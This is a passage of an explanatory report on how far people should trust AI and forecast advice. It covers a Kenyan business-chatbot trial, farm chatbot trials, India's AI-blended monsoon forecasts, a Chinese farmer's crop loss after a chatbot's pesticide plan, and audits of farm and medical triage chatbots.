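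The two groups seem to have differed in what they did next. Weak performers with the assistant were more likely than those without it to report discounts or advertising. Strong performers more often described changes specific to their business. One began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café and another found other sources of power to use during blackouts, and both credited the assistant.

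Otis and colleagues include two very different full conversations in the appendix to the published version. In one, a milk seller, a weak performer, had lost customers after a supplier's price increase forced the seller to charge more. The assistant suggested being open about the reason, giving small free gifts and making prices flexible. When the seller asked for more on prices, it proposed bulk discounts and occasional "buy one get one free" offers, which could easily have wiped out the remaining profit. It is not clear from the conversation whether the seller tried them.

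The seller then asked what else to sell and chose dairy products from the assistant's list. The seller later wrote that they had not found a reliable supplier, that customers did not like the new products and that yoghurt had failed. The assistant replied with another list, which began with making cheese.

The other conversation was with a strong performer who ran a fast-food business beside a minibus station with many competitors. The assistant suggested unusual dishes, a loyalty scheme and community events. The owner objected that unusual dishes would cost more to make, that the customers had low or middle incomes and that community events might be expensive. The assistant then used this local knowledge, which its first answer had lacked, to suggest cheap local ingredients, smaller portions and paper punch cards.

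The researchers had instructed the model to learn about the business before offering advice, but in both conversations it started with suggestions. So whether the advice fitted the business depended largely on what the owner thought to mention, much as in the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues. However, two conversations out of several hundred cannot show that strong performers usually objected more, and the overall comparison showed no clear difference in what the two groups wrote.

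Similar advice can produce opposite results. Suppose a chatbot offers a shopkeeper five ideas, of which two would raise her profit by 10% and three would lower it by 5%. If she picks one at random, she gains 1% on average. If she can recognise the good ideas and picks one of them, she gains 10%. If she picks the easiest one to carry out, such as a price cut, and it is a bad one, she loses 5%. The list is the same in each case, so testing the chatbot's answers alone would not show which users gain and which lose.

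### How strong is the evidence of harm?

The finding that weak performers lost money is more credible because the researchers had planned the comparison in advance, rather than searching through dozens of groups for a striking result. They also planned to compare men with women and frequent ChatGPT users with others, and found no clear differences. In the published appendix, they correct for the number of tests, since each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. After the correction, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if the assistant had no effect) is 0.02 for the weak performers' loss and 0.09 for the strong performers' gain. By the usual limit of 0.05, the trial gives good evidence that the assistant harmed weak performers, but only suggestive evidence that it helped strong ones.

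Owners reported their own revenue and profit, but a wish to please the researchers would have led those with the assistant to exaggerate their success, not their losses. The choice of scale is a more serious concern, because the results were weakest on a scale similar to a logarithm, which gives more weight to proportional changes in small businesses. The researchers argue that this scale is unsuitable because it gives too much weight to values near zero. Their argument is reasonable, but the results would be more convincing if they depended less on the scale.

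The trial was also short, so some of the weak performers' losses could have been investments that had not yet paid off, such as advertising that would bring in customers a few months later. The trial provides no evidence that they were.

The cause of the losses is much less certain than the losses themselves. In a draft from February 2024, Otis and colleagues concluded that weak performers did worse because they had asked for help with harder problems. In the later version, Otis and colleagues found no clear difference in the questions and attributed the losses to the choice of suggestions instead. Both explanations came from exploring the same conversations after the results were known.

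The figures on discounts and advertising also don't fit the later explanation neatly. In the published appendix, 41% of weak performers without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, and the assistant raised this to about 53%. But 55% of strong performers without the assistant also mentioned them, so discounts and advertising can't be bad for every business. They may have been wrong for the weaker businesses, those owners may have carried them out badly, or something else may have caused the losses.

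Nobody graded the suggestions for each business, so the trial cannot show how many were wrong. It also doesn't prove that weak performers had poor judgement. They started with lower revenue and profit, which could also reflect a bad location or too little capital. A discount that a large shop survives could ruin a small one even if both owners have equally good judgement. Farmers in Bangladesh who started with higher yields also gained more from the leaf colour chart, and they may have had better land as well as more skill.

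The researchers warned everyone who got the assistant that its advice might be incorrect or unhelpful and that they should think carefully about what to carry out. This warning evidently did not prevent the harm to weak performers. Because every user received it, the trial cannot show whether it helped at all.

It is unclear how far the result applies to other people and newer models. The participants were unusually well educated, since more than half had completed college. The appendix reports that 36% already used ChatGPT at least once a week, but *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' own article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that 80% had never used any generative AI. GPT-4 is also an old model now. A newer one might ask about costs before suggesting a discount, but the owner would still have to judge whether the answer suited her business.

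David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that the experiment was "just a few tweaks away" from something that would probably help most people. He mentioned human coaches as one possible way to make up for missing expertise, but the trial did not test coaches or any other change.

### Farm chatbots on trial

Two large trials are now testing chatbots with farmers. The Kenyan trial that Abate registered covers 600 villages in Nakuru County and about 3,000 farmers over two growing seasons. The researchers assigned 150 villages to each of four groups: the chatbot Farmer.Chat, a short video about a local farmer, both, or neither. The video is meant to raise farmers' aspirations and encourage them to try new things. Staff help farmers in the chatbot villages install the app and give them some advice on asking questions.

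The second trial is in the Oromia region of Ethiopia. The AEA RCT Registry's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026) describes a plan to follow more than 2,600 farming households in 317 villages until the end of 2027. In one group of villages, extension agents learn to use the chatbot. In another, the agents also encourage farmers with phones to use it themselves. A third group gets neither. Comparing the first two groups will show whether encouraging farmers to use the chatbot helps when a trained agent already uses it. No group has the chatbot without a trained agent, so the trial will not show how farmers fare with the chatbot alone.

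Both trials are still running, and both focus on average benefits.

| Trial | What it measures | What harm it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| **Business owners, Kenya** | Revenue and profit | Average losses, including those among initially weak performers |
| **Farmer.Chat, Kenya** | Use of advice, knowledge, farming practices, decision-making, production and income | Average losses across villages |
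| **Farmer.Chat, Ethiopia** | Use of the chatbot, knowledge, confidence, farming practices and production | Large average losses across villages |

The planned outcomes of the two farm trials include neither wrong answers nor losses caused by them. If farmers adopt more of the recommended practices, that will count as a success in both trials, even where the chatbot misidentified a crop's disease.

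Average income is too blunt a measure to reveal such cases. The Ethiopian trial's planners calculate that it can reliably detect changes in annual farm revenue of about 21% or more. That is three times the yield gain from RiceAdvice and far more than the typical gain from phone messages. If wrong answers cost one farmer in 50 half her revenue and the chatbot did nothing for anyone else, average revenue would fall by 1%, and the trial would almost certainly miss it. Even if one farmer in five lost all her revenue, the average loss of 20% would be slightly too small to detect reliably.

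The trial may also be less sensitive to changes in farming practices than its registration suggests. The registration lists the smallest detectable change in fertilizer use as 0.17 standard deviations, or 3.5 percentage points from a starting level of 45%. But if each farmer either uses fertilizer or doesn't, the standard deviation at that level is about 50 points, so 0.17 standard deviations is about 8.5 points. The figures for row planting and improved seed have the same problem. If the figures in standard deviations are the correct ones, the trial could miss changes in behaviour that its planners expect to see.

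Researchers could look for harm without changing either trial's basic design. They could ask agronomists to grade a random sample of the chatbot's answers, then find out what farmers did after receiving wrong ones. They could count severe crop losses in each group, as PxD did in Odisha. They could also follow Otis and colleagues and decide in advance to examine the farmers with the lowest yields separately, though smaller groups give less precise results. The Ethiopian researchers already plan to use data from the app, so they should at least be able to see what farmers asked.

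Even then, it would be hard to prove that a particular wrong answer caused a loss. Farmers who receive wrong answers may have asked about unusual problems, and those problems could have damaged their crops regardless of the chatbot's answer. A random sample of graded answers would still show how often farmers receive wrong ones, which adoption rates and average incomes do not measure.

### No neighbour received the same advice

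When a ministry texts the same fertilizer dose to every farmer in a district, one agronomist can check it first. According to AICCRA, farmers in two regions of Mali received 46,695 recommendations from RiceAdvice. Nobody could check that many one by one. The recommendations are more relevant to each field, but an expert is less likely to notice a mistake in one of them.

Neighbours are also less able to help a farmer spot bad advice when it is tailored. If farmers all get the same text message, they can compare harvests, and anyone who receives a very different dose will suspect a mistake. If an app recommends 80 kg to one farmer and 120 kg to her neighbour, both expect a difference and can't tell whether it reflects their soils and budgets or a wrong answer to one of the app's 20 questions. They also learn even less than usual about the advice by comparing harvests, because the dose, the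 field and the target yield all differ.

Researchers can still test the app as a whole. Arouna and colleagues found that farmers with the app harvested more on average than those without it, and they did not need to know whether each dose was right. Such a result gives a farmer good reason to trust the app, but she can't tell from it whether her own recommendation is one of the mistakes. A chatbot also changes over time as its makers replace the model, and two people with the same problem may describe it differently and get different answers.

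Tailored advice can be easier to check than this. A leaf colour chart also gives different advice for different plots, but every farmer uses the same strip and the same rule, so a neighbour can hold the strip against the same leaf and see whether she gets the same reading. If RiceAdvice or a chatbot listed the facts behind each recommendation, a farmer could notice that it was based on the wrong variety or last year's fertilizer price, even if she could not judge the dose.

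## Weather forecasts: advice that users can check afterwards

A farmer may never learn whether a fertilizer dose was right for her plot, but she will notice whether it rained. In the laboratory experiments by Jones and colleagues, people took an adviser's record into account only when they learned the correct answers, which farmers can learn by watching the weather. If this feedback is enough to make people rely on advice according to its accuracy, farmers should act on good forecasts and ignore useless ones. There is some evidence that they do, but a forecast issued once a year is much harder to check than it seems.

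### A monsoon forecast in Telangana

Farmers in the Indian state of Telangana must decide which crops to plant, and on how much land, before they know when the monsoon will arrive. Late rain shortens the growing season. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) estimates from district records across India that a three-week delay cuts rice yields by 2–3% and cotton yields by 5–9%. A farmer who expects late rain therefore has good reason to spend less and avoid cotton.

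A 2022 trial covered 250 villages, chosen because few of their fields had irrigation. Farmers in 100 villages were offered a forecast of the monsoon's start about 40 days ahead, farmers in 50 were offered insurance against late rain, and farmers in the other 100 were offered neither. Interviewers told farmers that the forecast had been accurate to within a week in 37 of the past 50 years and in all of the last ten. More than 85% of those offered the forecast took it. The forecast predicted that the rains would start between 11 and 19 June, pause, and become continuous after 29 June, which is roughly what happened.

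To measure prior beliefs, interviewers gave each farmer ten beans to spread over the two-week periods in which the monsoon might begin, with more beans on the more likely periods. Some farmers expected the rains up to four weeks earlier than others. The interviewers repeated the exercise about two weeks later. On average, farmers' expectations were about ten days off the true date in villages without the forecast, and about two and a half days (26%) closer in villages with it.

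Whether a forecast was good or bad news depended on what a farmer already believed, so Burlig and colleagues compared farmers with similar prior beliefs. They combined land planted, cash crops and spending on inputs into one index of farm investment.

| What the farmer had expected | What the forecast told her | Effect on investment, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| **Early rain** | The season will be worse than you think | −0.08 (p = 0.256) |
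| **Rain at about the usual time** | You are about right | No clear change |
| **Late rain** | The season will be better than you think | +0.31 (p = 0.001) |

The cut among farmers who had expected early rain could easily be due to chance, but the difference between them and farmers who had expected late rain is unlikely to be (p < 0.001). Across all three groups the effects average less than 0.1, so anyone who ignored prior beliefs might have concluded that farmers paid no attention to the forecast. The researchers had planned to use two groups but switched to three because about 40% of farmers already expected the rains within the forecast period. They got similar results when they used each farmer's expected date instead of groups.

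Floods hit many of the villages in early July. The farmers who had invested more because of the forecast harvested more, but their farm profits did not rise. Among farmers who escaped the floods, harvests and profits followed investment much more closely. The forecast had covered only the start of the rains, so the floods were not a forecasting error, though a farmer who planted extra land and saw it flood might not make that distinction. Among everyone offered the forecast, food consumption per person was 7% higher. A broader index of welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

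### How far farmers trusted the record

Farmers who fully believed the forecast's record should have changed their minds more. If a forecast is within a week of the true date 74% of the time and its errors follow a bell curve, those errors have a standard deviation of about 6.2 days. Burlig and colleagues put the standard deviation of the monsoon's start within an Indian district at about a week and a half. Someone who knows only the usual date should then move towards the forecast by

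10.5² ÷ (10.5² + 6.2²) ≈ 0.74,

or about three-quarters of the way. Farmers moved about a quarter of the way, or 30% if only those who took the forecast changed their beliefs. Even the top of the 95% interval is only about half. In Telangana itself the date varies more than in most districts, which makes the usual date a poorer guide and the case for following the forecast stronger.

By this calculation, farmers underused the forecast, although ten beans and two-week periods measure belief only roughly. The farmers also had no way to check the interviewers' claim of ten straight years of correct forecasts, and had reason to be somewhat suspicious of it.

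Farmers were probably more willing to act on the forecast because it came with the name of ICRISAT, an international crop research institute that is based in Telangana and has worked there for more than 50 years. The researchers worked with ICRISAT so that farmers would find the forecast credible. Farmers might have changed very little in response to a text with the same dates from an unknown number. But every forecast village got the forecast with ICRISAT's name attached, so the trial cannot show how much of the response was due to that name.

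### What one correct forecast proves

The forecast was right in the year of the trial, but its own record shows that it is off by more than a week about one year in four. In such a year, a farmer who had planted extra cotton because she expected timely rain could lose more than if she had never heard the forecast. The trial is good evidence that farmers act on a credible forecast, but it could not measure that loss or whether farmers would listen again the year after a miss.

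A farmer who relied on her own experience would be slow to learn whether a forecast was good. If dates vary as they do in a typical district, the usual date would be within a week of the actual one about half the time. Suppose she thinks a new forecast is equally likely to be right 74% of the time or to be no better than naming the usual date every year. She should put the chance that it is the better kind at 60% after one correct forecast, or at 34% after one miss. A miss should therefore change her estimate more than a success, but neither is conclusive. She would need about 32 seasons to tell the two kinds apart by the usual standards of significance and power.

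A farmer can easily check a yearly rain forecast against the rain that falls, but she sees only one result a year. Collecting enough results to judge the forecasts would take most of her working life, and the results would be comparable only if the forecasters never changed their method. A published 50-year record gives her the evidence at once, but she has to trust whoever compiled it.

### Do farmers respond more where forecasts are better?

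Since 1895 the India Meteorological Department has forecast each year's monsoon rainfall from snow cover, sea conditions and other signs that farmers cannot observe. In *Forecasting Profitability*, Rosenzweig and Udry (2013) used records of farm spending to see who acted on these forecasts. They measured forecast skill as the correlation between predicted and actual rainfall from July to September. Skill was low for India as a whole. When the department predicted above- or below-normal rain between 1999 and 2010, it was right only slightly more than half the time.

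But forecast skill varied by location. The correlation was 0.27 in four villages in Maharashtra and was not positive in two villages in Andhra Pradesh. The Maharashtra farmers invested more at planting when the department predicted more rain, while the Andhra farmers showed no clear response. Rosenzweig and Udry concluded that farmers respond more strongly where forecasts have more skill and not at all where they have none.

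*Assessing the Benefits of Long-Run Weather Forecasting for the Rural Poor* (Rosenzweig and Udry, 2019) repeated the analysis with 20 villages and later years. A pessimistic forecast cut planting investment by more than 18% in the villages where forecasts had skill and by 4.4% in the Andhra villages. Farmers in the Andhra villages may therefore have responded slightly, so it is a little too strong to say that they did not respond at all. In a national survey, investment did not follow the forecast in districts where it had no skill. In the 39 districts where it had some skill, each extra percentage point of predicted rain raised investment by 5.2% at the average level of skill.

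The estimates agree more on the direction of the response than on its size. The 2013 paper estimates that one more percentage point of predicted rain raised investment by 48% across the six villages, which is hard to believe. The 2019 estimate is 3.2% for villages where the forecasts had skill.

The studies are fairly good evidence that forecasts change how much farmers invest, because they compare the same farmer in years with different forecasts, and no farmer can influence what the department predicts. They are weaker evidence about why some farmers respond more than others, because accurate forecasts were not randomly assigned to districts. Districts with accurate forecasts also had more rain, more access to banks and better conditions for rice. A farmer who can borrow is better able to act on a favorable forecast, however much she trusts it. Adjusting for these differences barely changed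 the results, but Rosenzweig and Udry warn that differences they did not measure could still matter.

It is also unclear how farmers could have learned which forecasts to ignore. The skill estimates for the six villages are based on seven years of rainfall. For a single village, a correlation of 0.27 over seven years has a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.85, so even the researchers could hardly have told a useful forecast from a useless one. Older forecasts would not have helped much, because the department changed its statistical methods in 2003 and again in 2007, and it issued no regional forecasts from 1988 to 1998. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (Innovation Commission, 2025) cites the 2019 study as showing that farmers learn over time which forecasts are useful. The pattern fits that explanation, but the researchers did not observe anyone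 learning or ask farmers how accurate they thought the forecasts were.

Following an imperfect forecast also makes income less steady. Rosenzweig and Udry estimate that, for a typical swing between good and bad seasons, farmers in villages where the forecast has skill gain 11.5% in profit when it is right and lose as much when it is wrong. A forecast that is right six years in ten would raise profits by only 2.3% on average. In their 2013 paper's simulations, a farmer who follows forecasts has her worst year when she invests heavily because the forecast predicts good rain, and the rain fails. A household with no savings might sensibly ignore a forecast that would pay off in the long run.

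### Forecasts for the next few days

Short-range forecasts give users far more practice. A farmer who gets one every day sees 32 results in about a month, though weather comes in good and bad spells, so results from neighbouring days are less informative than results from separate years.

Rudder and Viviano tested daily short-range forecasts with farmers in Pakistan. According to the Innovation Commission, farmers who received them were less likely to irrigate or spray pesticide when the forecast was for heavy rain, which would have watered the field anyway or washed the pesticide off. Where more farmers received the forecasts, even neighbours who had received none talked more about the weather and changed what they did. In Telangana, by contrast, Burlig and colleagues found no sign that beliefs had spread to other households in the village. The difference may be that daily forecasts give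 people more to talk about. The Pakistani results show that farmers act on short-range forecasts, but not whether they rely on them more after a run of accurate ones.

When people rely on forecasts that are usually right, the remaining errors can be deadly. Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023), in *Fatal Errors*, compared deaths in the United States with temperature forecasts over twelve years. More people died when the forecast had been too mild, probably because people who expect mild weather take fewer precautions against heat or cold. Forecasts that were too extreme did not reduce deaths. They estimate that making forecasts 50% more accurate would save about 2,200 lives a year. These deaths do not in themselves prove that people trust forecasts too much. Users can compare a forecast with the actual temperature afterwards, but that is too late to prevent the deaths.

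### How India built its 2025 forecasts

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers. The forecasts combined old rainfall records with two AI models, Google's NeuralGCM and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' AIFS. Aitken and colleagues, who built this blend, found that NeuralGCM's own probabilities were overconfident. A model is overconfident if, for example, it gives the rains an 80% chance of arriving in each of ten weeks and they arrive in only six. A farmer who took such forecasts at face value would plant too readily.

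There were reasons to doubt that AI models could predict the start of the Indian monsoon well. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026), the study that guided the choice of models, points out that developers train these models to reduce average global errors over periods of less than a day, not to predict this event. The start that matters to a farmer is also hard to predict because it depends on the weather that follows. The team counted a wet spell as the start only if no ten-day dry spell followed within 30 days. Forecasting such a start two weeks ahead requires predicting about 45 days of rainfall, which current AI models cannot do well.

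The team took the missing information from 124 years of rain-gauge data. At each forecast, it ruled out the start dates that had already passed. In the region mentioned earlier, this raised the chance of the rains starting in the week after 26 June from 9% to 42%. The two figures imply that the rains had not started by 26 June in about 21% of years, and 9 ÷ 21 is roughly 42%.

A statistical model then learned from past seasons how much weight to give each source. It gives an AI prediction of a wet week more weight when the monsoon is due and less early in the season, when a wet week is more likely to be a false start. The weights also depend on how far ahead the forecast is. To test the blend, the team predicted each year from 2000 to 2024 using a model fitted to the other years. The blend's probabilities matched how often the rains came. For the week ahead, its error (the average squared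 difference between the probability and what happened) was about 15% lower than with the updated rainfall history alone. The advantage was smaller for later weeks but lasted through the fourth. Beyond one week, the AI models alone did not meet the team's standard for sending forecasts to farmers.

The 2025 monsoon was hard to forecast. It reached mainland India on 24 May, eight days early, and then stopped moving north for more than two weeks. Farmers who assumed that an early start in the south meant early rain at home would have been wrong, but the blend predicted the pause. The blend's error that year was about 20% lower than that of a forecast based only on historical dates. This gap was larger than usual because historical dates were unusually poor predictors in 2025, while the blend was about as accurate as in an ordinary year.

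### When the user and the forecaster check different things

A calibrated forecast can still look wrong to a farmer. The programme made one forecast for each square of two degrees of latitude and longitude, more than 200 km from north to south, and the rains do not reach every village in such an area on the same day. Users may also define the forecast event differently. In focus groups, farmers generally did not count rain in April or May as monsoon rain, so the team changed its definition to exclude early wet spells.

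The weather department defines the start of the monsoon differently, using the state of the atmosphere as well as rain. The ministry kept sending forecasts until the department had declared that the monsoon had reached at least half of an area, and this declaration sometimes came too late. In seven areas the rains had already begun, by the team's definition, before the first forecast went out. In five more, one forecast went out one to three days after the rains began. Aitken and colleagues reasonably left these forecasts out when they scored the model, since the delay did not reflect the model's skill. But farmers who received a forecast after the rains had started had no reason to leave it out when they judged the forecasts.

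Probabilities are even harder to check. If a message gives a 40% chance of rain next week, neither a wet week nor a dry one proves it wrong. Researchers can group thousands of such forecasts and count how often it rained, but one farmer sees only a few each season, all about the same event.

### What the phone surveys leave open

The government's figure of 31–52% of farmers changing their plans came from surveys by its own farmer call centres in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, Agri Times reports. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* reports that the organisers drew 7,275 farmers at random in Madhya Pradesh and 4,050 in Bihar. Random selection prevents the organisers from choosing satisfied users, but some of the farmers selected may not have answered the phone, and those who had ignored the text may have been less willing to discuss it.

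The larger problem is that the surveys had no comparison group. Farmers change their sowing dates whenever the rain is early or late, and in 2025 the monsoon stalled for weeks, so many would have delayed sowing without a text message. Some may also have given the forecast too much credit to please a government caller.

An earlier pilot shows that such answers may reveal little about accuracy. PxD's *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* reports that PxD and its partners sent forecasts to 9.45 million farmers in 2024, and that 90% of those surveyed said the information was useful for planting decisions. But 8.6 million of the recipients had been sent the weather department's forecast of total seasonal rainfall, the same kind of forecast that Rosenzweig and Udry had found to have little skill in much of India. Unless that forecast had improved greatly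 since then, or the survey mostly reached the other recipients, many of the farmers who called the information useful had received a forecast with little skill.

Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer from Madhya Pradesh, told the University of Chicago, whose researchers led the forecasting work, that in 2025 he prepared earlier and switched to more profitable crops because of the forecast. It proved accurate, and he said he would rely on such information in future. It was reasonable for his trust to rise, but a single correct forecast can justify only a modest increase.

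A randomized comparison in the state of Odisha should give better evidence. The state government sent the forecasts as recorded voice calls in 57 randomly chosen administrative blocks and not in about 60 others. Harigaya (2025), in *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)*, registered a plan to compare planting dates, crop choice and crop damage between the two groups of blocks. Farmers in both groups were also due to get the ministry's texts, so the trial will measure only the added effect of the calls. The researchers registered the trial in October 2025, two months after the first survey began, so readers can be less sure that they chose the outcomes before seeing any results.

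The forecasts were cheap enough that a small effect would justify them. The Innovation Commission, whose secretariat belongs to a research group that helped with the programme, puts the total cost at about $0.027 per farmer. Michael Kremer, a co-director of the forecasting initiative, estimates that farmers gain more than $100 for each dollar spent. At that cost, his estimate requires an average gain of about $2.70 per farmer, which is plausible, but the phone surveys did not measure it.

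### The 2026 season

In 2026 the weather department launched its own local forecasts of the monsoon's progress. Outlook Business quotes the minister responsible as saying that the forecasts combine conventional weather models with AI, come out every Wednesday, extend up to four weeks ahead and have a margin of error of about four days. It is unclear whether four days is an average or a maximum, or whether it applies to all four weeks. Forecasts are normally much less accurate for the fourth week than for the first.

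The monsoon arrived late and weak, and June rainfall was nearly 38% below normal, according to *Kharif 2026* (2026), an article by Cropin, a company that sells farm technology. By the first week of July, farmers had sown about a fifth less land than a year earlier. They may have been following a good forecast, ignoring a bad one, or just waiting for rain, so the delay does not show how well the forecasts performed.

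The department separately forecasts the date on which the monsoon will reach Kerala, at India's southern tip, and it got that date wrong in 2026. That error is no evidence that its local forecasts failed, because the date in Kerala has almost no correlation with the start of the rains elsewhere in the country. But a farmer in Bihar who hears on the news that the department got the monsoon wrong could still stop trusting the forecast for her own block. To find out whether she should, researchers need the probabilities that the department issued each Wednesday and the rain-gauge readings for each block. Aitken and colleagues archived their 2025 forecasts publicly as they made them, so others could check that nobody had adjusted them afterwards.

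## Audits, interviews and case reports: how errors arise and spread

Nobody keeps a public record of chatbots' advice to farmers and patients comparable to India's archive of monsoon forecasts, which anyone can check against the rain that fell. Researchers instead look for mistakes by running audits, in which they grade a chatbot's answers to test questions, or by interviewing users. Sometimes a journalist reconstructs a single case, from the advice to the loss.

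### A sesame field in Chuzhou

In July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer in Chuzhou, Anhui province, China, lost 150 mu (about 25 acres) of sesame seedlings after following a chatbot's plan. The fullest account is 凤凰网安徽's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), which gives only his surname, Wu. The reporter read Wu's conversation with the app. 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026) identifies the app as Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot made by ByteDance.

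Wu had started using the app a little over a year earlier. He told the reporter that he half doubted its answers at first but gradually came to follow it completely. He asked it about everything, including when to spray and fertilize. On 10 July he asked about his sesame, and the app wrote a full plan for spraying a hundred mu from the air with two weedkillers and two insecticides. The day after he sprayed, the weeds and the sesame were both dying, the sesame faster than the weeds.

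When Wu asked the app what had gone wrong, it identified one of the weedkillers it had recommended as the cause. A local pesticide shop told the reporter that this product is meant for soybean fields and must not be sprayed on sesame. Agricultural technicians said it can be used with some other crops, but only if the farmer aims it at the weeds, because spraying the whole field would kill the crop. So the plan recommended both the wrong product and the wrong way to apply it.

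The app displayed a warning in small print at the top of the conversation that AI output could be wrong and that users should verify it. Wu said he had never noticed it, and that a single sentence in the plan telling him to be careful would have prevented the loss. The app's customer service replied that the app had no knowledge base of its own and combined public information from the web. Staff said they would look for the site that had caused the mistake and record his loss, but the reporter had heard nothing more by publication.

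Wu could have called Anhui's farm advice hotline, where technicians answer questions about pesticides. 百姓关注 reports that local offices can also send someone to look at a field.

One case proves that this kind of loss can happen, and Wu's account shows how a user can stop checking. Finding out how often such losses occur would require a count of everyone who asked a chatbot about spraying, including those who got good advice and those who ignored the advice they got. Newspapers also choose which cases to report. They will not cover a farmer who ignores sound advice and harvests a little less, so press reports would make overtrust look like the larger problem even if underuse cost farmers more.

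We also don't know how good Wu's reasons for trusting the app were. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* describes months of successful advice, but in the Chinese report Wu says only that the earlier answers were fairly thorough, which he could have judged just by reading them. Even if they were all correct, correct answers about when to fertilize are weak evidence that a system will be right about which chemicals kill sesame.

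### Where mistakes enter

Wu's plan could have gone wrong in at least three ways before he saw it. A web page may have wrongly recommended the weedkiller for sesame, which would be an error in the source. The system may have found a correct page about soybeans and applied it to sesame, which would be a retrieval failure. Or the language model may have written a recommendation that no page contained, which would be a generation failure. The plan would look the same to the user in all three cases, and the company's staff did not know which had happened.

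Source material that is correct in one place can also be wrong in another. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) report in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* that advice on rice pests differs substantially between Bihar, in India, and western Kenya, because the pests and the regulations differ. In the UK experiment by Bean and colleagues, a chatbot gave a British user the Australian emergency number. Advice also goes out of date, for example when a government bans a pesticide that older manuals recommend.

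Translation adds another risk. Tom's Hardware relied on a machine translation of a Taiwanese article about Wu, and the translation garbled the names of all four chemicals. Its readers were unlikely to use the chemicals, but farmers might, so a farm chatbot that translates from English manuals into a local language has to get such names right. If speech recognition gets the name of the crop wrong, the farmer may receive advice that is correct for a different crop.

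Once the advice leaves the system, people can change it. Some Bangladeshi farmers sent relatives to the leaf colour chart training, and those relatives may not have passed on the rule. Patients can overlook the right diagnosis in a chatbot's answer. Errors can also occur when someone measures and applies the dose. The farmers who were offered charts still spread nearly twice the recommended amount of urea per application.

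Small risks add up along such a chain. Suppose there are seven steps (source material, retrieval, generation, translation, intermediary, the user's reading and the application), and each goes right 98% of the time. If nobody catches a mistake later, the user does the right thing only 87% of the time, since 0.98⁷ ≈ 0.87. But later steps can also correct earlier mistakes. For example, whoever sold Wu the weedkiller could have saved his crop by asking what he was growing.

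### Grading farm advice fact by fact

Singh and colleagues work for Digital Green, the organisation behind Farmer.Chat, and their audit covers the middle of this chain. They began with nearly 12,000 questions that farmers had asked. Agricultural experts corrected and completed draft answers from language models, and the researchers split each corrected answer into separate facts, about nine on average, such as "apply 60 kg of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting rice". They held back 1,197 questions for testing.

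The audit gives each model two main scores. Recall is the share of the experts' facts that the model's answer included. Precision is the share of the facts in the model's answer that were on the experts' list.

| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B** | 13.4% | 94.2% |
| **GPT-4o Mini** | 26.2% | 64.3% |
| **GPT-4o** | 28.5% | 64.9% |
| **Gemini 1.5 Pro** | 42.1% | 56.2% |
| **GPT-4o Mini, trained on the experts' facts** | 50.3% | 53.3% |
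| **GPT-4o, trained on the experts' facts** | 51.1% | 52.2% |

Llama 3 8B reached high precision because its answers contained very little information. The ordinary GPT-4o Mini gave two or three of the nine facts in a typical expert answer, and the trained version gave four or five, along with more that the experts had not listed. In a blind comparison of these two versions, agronomists preferred the trained one for 203 of 308 questions.

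A model's answer may score low on precision because it includes sound advice that the experts left out. Part of the gain from training may also come from learning what these particular reviewers liked to include, because the same process produced the training and test answers.

To find dangerous mistakes, the researchers separately looked for contradictions, such as a different dose or a "do" where the experts had written "do not". In 200 questions about pesticides, ordinary models had a contradiction rate of 3.2%. The rate was 1.4% for trained models whose facts a second model had rewritten as a friendly answer with safety precautions. The difference, about six contradictions against three, could easily be chance. At most two answers gave more than twice the recommended dose, but two in 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%.

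Even an error rate of a few per cent matters for pesticides. The spraying plan in the earlier example, which could kill a whole crop, is no longer worthwhile once it is wrong 3.2% of the time. Most contradictions would do much less damage, but the example shows why an average accuracy score is a poor guide to safety.

Digital Green argues that leaving out a precaution is usually worse than adding a slightly imprecise recommendation, so it accepts lower precision. This seems right for advice on sowing or watering but is less convincing for pesticides, where one wrong product can ruin the field even if the rest of the plan is complete.

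Scores also varied by topic. On a measure that combines recall and precision, the trained GPT-4o Mini averaged 61% for irrigation but only 23% for when to harvest vegetables. There were only about 11 test questions for each combination of crop and topic, so the exact figures are unreliable. The researchers think the model did worse on vegetable harvests because it was trained on fewer examples about vegetables and because the right time to harvest depends on weather, variety and market. A farmer who has had good answers about irrigation has no way of knowing whether the model is weak on the next topic.

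Digital Green evaluated its own system, and most of the models are old. Current ones probably do better, although Wu got his plan from a product that people were using in the summer of 2026.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

Auditors of medical chatbots often test triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means advising more urgent care than the patient needs. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

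Three physicians had used published guidelines to agree on the right advice for each case. The researchers sent ChatGPT Health 16 versions of every case, varying the patient's race and sex, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. It had to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency room now). The researchers told it to use only the information given and to choose even if it would normally ask a question. Thirty of the cases had a single right answer.

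| Right advice | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stay at home** | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| **See a doctor within weeks** | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| **See a doctor within 24–48 hours** | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| **Go to the emergency room now** | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

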